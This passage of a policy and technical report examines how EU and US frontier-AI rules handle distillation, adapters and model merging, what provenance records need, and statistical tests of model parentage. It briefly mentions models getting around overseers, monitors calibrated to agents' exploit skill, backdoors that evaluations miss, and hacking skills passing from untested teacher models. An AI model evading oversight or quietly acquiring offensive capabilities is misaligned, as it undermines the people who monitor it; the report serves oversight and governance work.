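6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 9 × 10²³ operations. If each repair is 5,000 tokens long, training the adapter on the 10,000 chosen repairs takes at most 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all 50,000 repairs with a 200-billion-parameter checkpoint would take about 10²⁰. Even the total of the two is less than 1/8,000 of the threshold.

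A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it compares its modification with a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The adapter would still be about 1/300 of the lower threshold.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That is reasonable, but smaller modifications can also have a large effect. In the SWE-gym experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on 491 examples nearly tripled a model's score at repairing software. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't say whether successive changes count together toward the threshold, so a company could presumably train one small adapter after another without reaching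 it.

It is sometimes unclear who made a change, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. A customer who never receives the weights may not count as the modifier, and the change might then fall within the lifecycle of the original developer's model.

### Relief for models that are "similarly safe or safer"

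Repeating a full assessment for every variant of a model would be expensive, so the Code makes some exceptions. The third draft had a category of "safely derived models", which explicitly included distilled ones. A developer could skip the Code's safety measures for such a model if it met several conditions, which *Key concerns* sets out:

- The original model had been through the full risk process, was already on the market and had no unresolved safety flaws.
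- The developer understood the original's design, abilities and safeguards well enough. The draft assumed this for open models and for the developer's own.
- The new model scored no higher than the original on leading tests of general capability, within a small margin of error.
- The developer had no reason to expect the change to raise general capabilities, weaken safeguards or worsen the model's propensities.
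- The developer foresaw no new kinds of systemic risk.

Under the final Code, developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and risk reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The draft's first condition helps guard against transfer, because an internal specialist that nobody had assessed could not serve as the original. But the developer compares the student's test scores with those of only one original, and a student can have several teachers. A developer could compare a distilled model with its well-tested general ancestor and overlook an untested hacking specialist that also taught it. General tests might not reveal the difference, since few of their questions concern offensive hacking. Under the last two conditions, the developer would notice its influence only if they considered what the specialist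 might have passed on.

The industry paper proposed loosening the score condition so that a new model would qualify if it scored no higher than the original in a majority of relevant categories. It suggested six categories, including spatial understanding and long documents. A model could then be far better than the original at both software engineering and autonomous tool use and still qualify on the other four. Those two categories are probably the most relevant to hacking, so the change would have weakened the condition for the capabilities that matter most to a fleet operator.

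### California and New York leave the trigger to the developer

In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California and New York have enacted frontier-AI laws, and so has Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

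A developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

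The law doesn't say how much change is substantial, but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides. Companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore write their own rules for when a change requires a new report. A company must follow its published framework, and *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A framework could measure modification by added computing, test scores or changes in use. If it considers only computing, a distilled skill or a small adapter would barely count as a change, so a customer running a fleet of agents should first check how the framework defines substantial change.

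The law requires no transparency report for a checkpoint that stays inside the company, because to "deploy" a model means making it available to a third party. But a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also review its assessments before using a model extensively in-house. By default, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of internal use every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so customers would not normally see them.

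New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same threshold, the same duty to report on substantially modified versions and nearly the same duties on internal use. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the RAISE Act covers them. It probably doesn't cover most of them, because the Act, like California's law, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A company that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a frontier model does not seem to qualify.

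### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came closer than any of these rules to addressing capability transfer directly. The New York State Senate's text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The teacher model had to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million.

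The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed that clause, as Cooley reports and the statutory text confirms. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the entire original article and replaces it. The new definition of a frontier model uses only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and does not mention distillation. The New York State Senate's matching bill has the same definition. The amendment also dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits.

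The clause would have missed many cases anyway. An earlier text of the bill from the New York State Senate defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That definition would not have covered the multi-teacher method that several large labs now use, because the specialist teachers and the student branch from one checkpoint and are the same size. It probably would not have covered a model that only graded answers for reinforcement learning either. The $5 million minimum would also have excluded almost every adapter.

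Even so, the clause took into account that a student's abilities can depend on the computing that went into its teacher, which no current state definition does. New York could recover some of the lost information without a new law, because the amended Act lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements. The regulator could, for example, ask large developers which models they had used as teachers.

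California could also update its definition of a frontier model. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies. Verification is difficult for any distillation clause, because outsiders often can't tell which model another was distilled from.

### A federal proposal

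Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no distillation clause.

Its unusual definition of "substantial modification" covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This would catch some important changes that a computing threshold misses, such as releasing weights, which takes no training. But the definition focuses on deployment, while capabilities transfer during training. If a developer trained a model on the work of another model that specializes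 in hacking, then served it to the same customers in the same way, the definition wouldn't clearly apply.

The definition is also somewhat circular, since a change is substantial only if it calls for an assessment, and the developer must know whether the change is substantial to decide what it must disclose. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write detailed criteria. The department could include new teachers or new training data, though it would have to stretch the phrase "how such model is deployed". It could not lower the computing threshold to cover distilled models, because the bill only lets it raise the threshold.

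### A student at 3 × 10²⁴ and a teacher at 2 × 10²⁶

For example, a teacher might be trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a student with 3 × 10²⁴, 1.5% as many. The student has its own starting weights, and both are general-purpose language models supplied in the EU and the United States.

| Rule | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| EU: basic duties for general-purpose models | Covered | Covered |
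| EU: duties for systemic risk | Presumed covered | Depends on how it learned |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, original text | Covered | Depends on the price of computing |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended text | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (proposal) | Would be covered | Would not be covered |

The Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose, so the basic EU duties apply to it. These duties cover documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, but don't require testing for dangerous capabilities.

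Whether the student crosses the EU's higher threshold depends on how much computation the teacher used during distillation. Suppose the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, and so needs about 10¹² operations to read or write one. Writing 800,000 private answers of 10,000 tokens each would add 8 × 10²¹ operations, which hardly changes the student's total. But if the student has 30 billion parameters and learned from the teacher's probabilities throughout its training, on about 17 trillion tokens, the teacher's share would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That would bring the total to roughly 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold.

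The guidelines don't mention this second case. They exclude the computing used to train the teacher, but their general rule counts all computing that contributes to the student's capabilities, and the teacher's scoring clearly contributes. If that reading is right, the EU rules cover the student if it copies probabilities on a huge scale, but probably don't if it learns from a modest set of excellent answers. The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever the total amount of computing.

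Whether New York's original clause applied would have depended on the price of hardware, so a developer could have avoided it by finding a cheaper supplier. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a chip has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that rate, or 1.78 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the student would need about 1.7 million chip-hours, so its training would cost more than $5 million only if each chip-hour cost more than about $2.97.

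The answer could change in California and New York if the developer made the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest. The student would then plausibly count as a modification of the teacher, so the teacher's original 2 × 10²⁶ training operations would be included in its total and make it a frontier model. The EU also counts the training behind any weights that a developer reuses. A student with the same size and skills but fresh weights could still be outside the state laws.

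The state laws' duties on internal use may not fill this gap. They require a large developer to manage the risks of using the teacher, including using it to write training data. But under both laws, a catastrophic risk has to arise from an incident in which a frontier model itself does something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. If the student carries out the attack, a developer could argue that no frontier model was involved. A regulator might reply that the teacher materially contributed to the harm, but the definition seems to require both that contribution and an incident involving a frontier model. If another company made the student from the teacher's answers, that company might have no duties under either law.

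## What must a provenance record contain to catch each route?

To catch all four routes, a provenance record must list every model that supplied weights, text, probabilities or grades to the finished system, with test results for each. Existing formats can hold much of this information, but none has a dedicated place for all of it, and most public records are too sparse to help. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record, but using it to prove that a large model's recorded training history is true isn't yet practical.

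### Lineage as a graph

The natural form for such a record is a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a checkpoint, an adapter, a dataset, a grader or a finished agent. Each edge points from a node to something it came from and is labeled with the relationship. "Trained on" links a model or adapter to a dataset. "Scored by" links a model's answers to the grader that marked them or the teacher that supplied probabilities for them. "Merged from" links a merged model to its parents, and "loaded with" links an agent to the base model and adapters it runs on. The graph also needs a "written by" edge from each synthetic dataset to the model that produced it, because otherwise the trail would end at the dataset.

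An agent's lineage is everything a reviewer can reach by following the arrows. For the coding fleet, they look like this:

| From | Edge | To | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | loaded with | Base model | Yes |
| Coding agent | loaded with | Repair adapter | No |
| Repair adapter | trained on | 10,000 chosen repairs | Not a model |
| 10,000 chosen repairs | written by | Internal checkpoint | No |
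| 10,000 chosen repairs | scored by | Grader | No |

A record that lists only the base model contains just the top row, so everything in it looks safe. A more careful company might also list the adapter and the file of repairs, but it would still miss the checkpoint and the grader, which are one step further along.

Reviewers can also follow the arrows backwards. Suppose testers later discover that the checkpoint is good at writing exploits, and that one of the company's 20 adapters learned from it. That adapter is part of 20 of the company's 211 systems, once alone and once with each of the other 19 adapters. With the graph, the company could retest those 20 first instead of having to treat all 211 as suspect.

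### What hashes and signatures prove

The graph is useful only if each node refers to one exact file. A name like "Claude" or "the March checkpoint" is too vague, as MiniMax's switch between two Claude models showed. A cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file of any size, solves this problem. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

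A digital signature links a hash to a person or organisation. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing whole models. The format lists the hash of every file, such as the weights and settings, and puts one signature over the list. If someone alters a file after signing, the check fails.

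The signature shows who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. If the engineers in the coding example falsely wrote "all repairs by human programmers" and signed it, the signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims that a file is intact from claims about how someone made it and claims about its properties, such as a test score. In each case, users must decide whether they trust the signer, and they can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false.

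CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. A hash identifies only exact copies. If an engineer merges an adapter into the base model's weights, the new file's hash matches neither original, and only a recorded edge connects the new file to them.

### A rule for testing again

With the graph, an operator could make it a rule to retest the complete system whenever any ancestor is untested or stronger than assumed in the last evaluation. In the coding example, either the untested checkpoint or the untested grader would trigger a new test.

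The operator could sometimes clear an ancestor by testing it directly. Suppose the company set its monitors assuming its agents could exploit at most 30% of a standard set of flaws. If the checkpoint exploits 20%, it no longer triggers the rule. If it exploits 55%, the company has to test every system that descends from it.

If taken literally, the rule would apply to almost every model forever, since nearly every base model has an untested ancestor. A workable version would stop tracing ancestry at any model that has had a full evaluation, because that evaluation measured whatever the model had gained from its own ancestors. This gives up some protection, particularly against backdoors, which evaluations often miss. The rule also needs a way to handle adapters, which can't run alone. An adapter could pass if its record names every model that contributed to its training data and each of those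 models passes. A downloaded adapter with unknown training data would count as untested.

The rule would still miss some gains. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, and one of the merges described earlier outscored the specialist it drew on. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written text can also weaken a model's refusals without adding an ancestor. An operator therefore needs scheduled tests as well. The rule's advantage is that it depends on what the ancestors can do, so even a small adapter far below every legal computing threshold can trigger it.

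Software could enforce part of the rule. CoSAI recommends that organisations check signed claims against a written policy just before they load a model. A server could use the same check to refuse any adapter with an untested ancestor.

### Fields for each route

| Route | Edges | Fields the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | trained on, written by, scored by | Exact version of every teacher; whether it supplied text, probabilities or scores; which prompts went to which teacher; whether teacher and student share a base |
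| Synthetic data | trained on, written by, scored by | The model behind each task, answer and grade; the grader's instructions; the full set before selection, including rejected examples |
| Model merging | merged from | Hash of every parent; the method, coefficients and any random seed; the shared base |
| Adapter sharing | loaded with | Hash of the adapter; the base it learned on and the base it now runs on; its training data; how the server combines adapters; a log of which adapter handled each request |

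Every route also needs test results tied to the hashes of the exact system that testers used, along with the version of its harness.

The rejected examples are easy to overlook. Without the other 40,000 repairs, a reviewer can see what the grader chose but can't tell whether it favoured certain kinds of repair. A reviewer can use the shared-base field to judge whether to expect strong unintended transfer, and so how far to trust a filtered dataset.

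### What existing formats can hold

A developer writes a model card to describe a model's purpose, training and limits. The card can contain anything, including the name of a teacher, but it is mostly free text that software can't reliably search. Model pages on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, also have a field for the base model, which can label the new model as a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. The field has no label for a teacher or a grader.

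SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Both now cover AI models. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the relationships available in version 3.0.1. "trainedOn" links a model to a dataset, and "generates" can link a teacher model to the dataset it wrote, so SPDX can express the checkpoint's role in the coding example. SPDX has no relationship for "scored by" or "merged from". A company could record a grader as a tool and a merge as a build with several inputs, but a search for graders would then also return ordinary software tools.

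SPDX 3.1, which had its first release candidate in January (SPDX, 2026), may improve on this. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the new version has 76 relationship types, up from 59, and describes it as a knowledge graph instead of a flat file.

In CycloneDX 1.7, a "pedigree" field lists a model's ancestors, each of which can have its own bill of materials, so the format can already record a lineage graph for weights. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, tells developers to use the field for fine-tuning, compression, format changes, pruning and adapters, but its list omits distillation and merging. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces a version due in autumn 2026 that records the evidence for each conclusion and the name of whoever reached it, so an auditor could contradict a supplier within the same document.

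The clearest mention of distillation is in voluntary guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes "models used for distillation or finetuning" in a model's lineage. The guidance also calls for a hash of the model and a signature from the record's author. However, lineage is only one part of a general description of the model, so a company could follow the guidance by describing the lineage in a sentence that no software could trace.

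OpenSSF's format complements the others because it protects files but doesn't yet describe their origins. Maruseac and colleagues write that the group hopes to add details such as the sources of training data. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI.

### The EU's questions about synthetic data

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, which covers teacher models better than most technical formats do. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must say whether they used synthetic data, name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and give information about other models they used, including their own unreleased ones. The template's questions cover distillation and AI feedback during reinforcement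 learning.

Published summaries don't cover AI models that only clean or enrich data. In the coding example, the checkpoint would belong in the summary, but the grader might not, because choosing the best fifth of the repairs could count as cleaning. The company probably wouldn't have to publish a summary for its adapter, because the adapter changes the model far too little to make the company the provider of a new one.

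Two other gaps affect larger developers. A developer reports a public synthetic dataset compiled by someone else in a different section, where it must name the dataset if it is large but not the model that generated it. The question about parent models covers only those already on the EU market, so a developer that merged five internal specialist models wouldn't have to name them there. The summary also contains no test results, because its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

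| Format | Parent models | Teacher | Grader | Merge coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Hugging Face base-model field | Yes | No | No | No |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Yes | Yes, if it wrote the data | General fields only | General fields only |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Yes | General fields only | General fields only | General fields only |
| OpenSSF model signing | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
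| EU training summary | If on the EU market | Yes, with the exception for public data | For reinforcement learning; unclear for filtering | No |

### How complete are real records?

Public records rarely contain enough to build such a graph. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that 67% had a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, but their quality was very uneven. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected cards by hand and found that about 80% gave no insight into how the developer had trained the model.

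Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured completeness in more detail, field by field, in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The resulting bills of materials scored 54.3 out of 100 on average for completeness, and none scored above 68.7.

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
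|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zero is probably too low, since some developers do describe their training, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's own limits may affect which fields it fills. The low figure for datasets is more worrying, because without a dataset no one can trace the model back to a teacher or grader. Even these scores overstate how useful the records are for such tracing. No scored field is specifically for a parent model, a teacher or a grader, so a record could get full marks and still omit all three.

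These figures describe public models. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for companies' internal records, which would matter more for a fleet built from private checkpoints.

### Missing entries, web text, cost and secrecy

A reader can't easily tell whether a record is complete. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued jointly with 17 other organisations, applies to AI systems as well as other software. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, it adds hashes and signatures and raises the number of basic fields from seven to 17, but it creates no legal duty and provides no way to detect what a supplier has left out. A record should at least distinguish "none" from "unknown", so that an operator can treat an unknown teacher model as an untested one.

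Omissions can also be innocent, as with Cursor, which couldn't know everything that went into Kimi. In the EU, the AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the training summary correctly, and failures can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it won't check whether a developer used a specific piece of content. Exposing a deliberate omission usually requires a whistleblower, internal logs or evidence from the models.

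Text from the web is a problem even for honest developers, since they can't know which models wrote it. In the EU summary, large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by volume of content, but not the share of AI-written text. At best, a record can include an "unknown authors" node with the dates of collection. The dates rule out models that didn't exist when the text was collected, but they can't rule out models that did, so a strict version of the re-test rule would flag every recent base model. The only practical stopping point is a thorough evaluation of the base model.

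The records need little storage. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so separate hashes for all 50,000 repairs would take up only 1.6 megabytes. For on-policy distillation, a log of which teacher scored each answer would be enough to identify the teachers, so a company needn't store their enormous lists of probabilities. The main expenses are the staff time needed to connect records across teams and the extra evaluations that good records would trigger.

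Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, since a full lineage would show competitors how a company builds its models. The Commission's form reflects this concern by not requiring the exact mix of training data. Hashes partly solve this problem. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that companies often can't or shouldn't put raw datasets in a bill of materials, and recommends identifiers and hashes instead. A company could publish a dataset's hash now and show the file to an auditor after an incident. The auditor would know that the company hadn't changed the file since publishing the hash, but not that the company had trained on it.

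### Can anyone verify a training claim?

The most usable approach is to have a neutral third party record the training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents an open-source platform that does this. It records the base model, datasets, settings and results during training, then signs the record, so nobody has to rely on the developer's own account. It covers only the training step, so if the company in the coding example had used it, the record would include the file of repairs but not the checkpoint that wrote them. Erfan and colleagues also describe systems that use secure hardware to produce evidence about training, including AICert, which ties dataset hashes and training settings to the resulting model.

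An auditor can also repeat part of the training. In an approach called proof of learning, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes as an early step in this field, the developer keeps evidence of how the model changed during training. Suppose a log has 1,000 stretches of training, ten of them false, and an auditor repeats 50 at random. Each false stretch has a 95% chance of escaping, so the probability of catching at least one is about

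1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Repeating 300 stretches would raise it to about 97%, but would cost 30% as much as the original training.

Statistical checks take less computation. For a short time after training on an example, a language model fits it unusually well, so an auditor can test whether saved checkpoints match the claimed order of the data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) warns that these methods are poor at detecting undeclared additions. This weakness is serious here because the entry missing from the record is often an extra dataset from an unnamed teacher.

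Zero-knowledge proofs would offer the strongest guarantee. They let a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to show that a model trained on an approved dataset while keeping the dataset secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first proves that certain hidden data produced certain hidden weights. Auditors can then ask questions about either. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs that a model with secret weights gets a claimed result on known text. A company could use similar proofs to support claims about an internal checkpoint, though a result on fixed text is a poor substitute for watching an agent try to break into a network.

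These methods are still mostly prototypes. *Training Witnesses* says they are usually too slow to be practical, and cites a system that takes just under a second per training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If time scaled in proportion to model size, a model with 8 billion parameters would need up to 13 minutes per update, and 10,000 updates could take three months.

Faster proofs wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect proof that the adapter learned from a certain file doesn't show who wrote the file. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from a model's training data to each of its outputs. Every repair could then carry a signature that identified the checkpoint, but Sharif says no system in commercial use does this. A dishonest company could also remove the signatures. An operator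 could treat all unsigned data as the work of an untested model, but then human programmers would need a way to prove they had written their own repairs.

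## Can a model's parentage be tested when its records are missing?

A model's parentage can be tested without records if the model inherited weights from its parent. Fine-tuning, merging, compression and adapters all leave traces of the parent's weights, and several tests can detect these traces even after long further training. The most reliable tests compare the two models' weights. Others need only the models' answers, and the best of these also identify most related pairs, but they make more errors than weight comparisons. None of the tests below is designed to find a teacher model that supplied only text, probabilities or grades.

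### What each test assumes

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

A statistical test of parentage starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two models are unrelated in some precise sense. The test produces a p-value, the probability that the models would look at least this similar if the null hypothesis were true. A very small p-value is evidence that the models are related.

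The tests define "related" differently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the order in which a parent saw its training data. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searches a pool of candidates for several ancestors at once. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) checks whether two models make the same unusual mistakes.

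| Test | Null hypothesis | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from the possible parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The two models started from separate random weights | Weights | Weights |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect has no connection with the order of the parent's training data | Probabilities for chosen text, or answers that allow an estimate | Some of its training data, in order |
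| Qiu and colleagues | All candidates are equally close to the suspect | Answers | Answers from every candidate |
| Stemma | No formal one; a score above a threshold counts as a match | Answers | Probabilities for each answer option |

The meaning of a result depends on which definition is used. Under the first, a student with fresh weights counts as independent of its teacher even if it learned everything from that teacher. Under the third, a small p-value shows only that one candidate is unusually close to the suspect, which could also happen if the two models were trained on similar data.

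### Comparing the weights

Zhu and colleagues rely on the fact that fine-tuning rarely changes which unit of a network does what. They pair each unit in a layer of one model with a unit in the same layer of the other, making the paired units' weights as similar as possible overall. Then they check whether paired units have the same position in the layer. Unit 12 usually pairs with unit 12 when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, while the pairing is effectively random when the models are independent. A rank correlation between the two sets of positions gives an exact p-value even when the match is imperfect.

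The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

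This version works only if both models have the same shape, and someone who disguises a copy can defeat it. A second version compares how the units respond to inputs, so it also works on models with different designs. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for 141 independent pairs behaved much like p-values, and its results for every related pair were close to zero. It can also find partial inheritance. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test showed which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from.

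Merged models are harder to trace because investigators want to know the proportions in which the parents were combined, as well as which models they were. The modelDNA tool can often recover both. It samples weights at the same positions in every model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. Because a merged model's weights are a weighted sum of its parents' weights, its samples are the same weighted sum of theirs.

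The two-weight example from the section on merging shows how this works. The base had weights of 1.0 and 2.0, and merging the two specialists at half strength gave 1.4 and 2.5. The merge therefore changed the weights by 0.4 and 0.5. If a and b are the unknown coefficients of the coding and mathematics specialists, then

0.6a + 0.2b = 0.4

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.5

The only solution is a = b = 0.5. With real models, Bin Adil and Aamir fit about half a million samples for each type of weight matrix. On a merge that combined DARE and TIES and had published settings, their estimates came within 0.011 of the true coefficients. A company that had lost its merge settings could probably reconstruct them this way if it still had the parent models.

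Further training makes a merge harder to detect. The tool's score for evidence of a merge is near 1 for a merged model with no further training and about 0.4 for one that someone fine-tuned afterwards. A fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can score about 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only above 0.30. It also can't determine how much each of two parents contributed if their training changed the weights in nearly the same way.

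Bin Adil and Aamir tested simpler descent by comparing 15 models with eight possible bases. The tool identified all 13 related pairs and raised no false alarms on the 107 unrelated ones. With only 107 unrelated pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. A version of Mistral 7B compressed to roughly four bits per weight still had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Another weight-based method, *SELF* (2025), detected pruned versions of Llama 2 7B and linked a merged Japanese model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to its source models.

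### Huawei, Alibaba and a correlation of 0.927

A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to interpret a weight comparison. Huawei had just released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On 4 July, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis that linked it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two resulting curves. The post also pointed to a notice left in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

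Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also acknowledged drawing on other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards.

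The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse code without reusing weights, so the notice is consistent with both sides' accounts. The correlation is more relevant, but the typical range for unrelated models, 0.3 to 0.7, comes from HonestAGI's own analysis. Each curve also has only one point per layer, so two models with similar designs or training methods might produce similar curves. HonestAGI's post disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that a web archive kept a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers.

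A test like Zhu and colleagues' second one would give stronger evidence, because it compares thousands of individual units and works on models of different sizes. On the published evidence, HonestAGI had good grounds for an investigation but had not proved that Huawei copied Alibaba's weights.

### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order of the examples is random and effectively unique to one training run. Models tend to predict examples from late in training slightly better than those from earlier. If a suspect model predicts a parent's later training examples slightly better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from that run. An independent model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on the same examples in a different order.

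Kuditipudi and colleagues run the test on a random sample of the parent's training examples, recording each example's place in the training order. They compare the suspect model's probability for each example with that of a reference model known to be independent, which adjusts for how predictable the text is. They then calculate the rank correlation between the adjusted probabilities and the training order, and convert it to a p-value.

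The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation r and n examples, the strength of the evidence in standard deviations is approximately

r × √n

If r is 0.01, then 100,000 examples give 3.2 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.0008. A million examples give 10 standard deviations, or a p-value below 10⁻²².

The test covered 41 models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for 25 of the 29 Pythia models and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo models. The test essentially failed on three of the smallest Pythia models, which had 1.4 billion parameters and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning. The person running the test sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold, and the calculation guarantees that rate if the developer shuffled the data.

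According to its documentation, the widely used research model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed. The test found no trace of that version's order but a very strong trace of the original's (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so the "deduped" label is almost certainly wrong.

The signal also survives a lot of further training. It was still clear in an OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens, and in a later version after another 2.3 trillion, although the later version took four times as much querying and gave weaker evidence.

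The 41 models included some that developers had made by averaging several fine-tuned versions, but Kuditipudi and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate for them. For these models, the test would mainly identify the base model that the versions shared. Identifying a particular fine-tuned version would require the order of its own training data, which a company could easily save for versions it makes internally.

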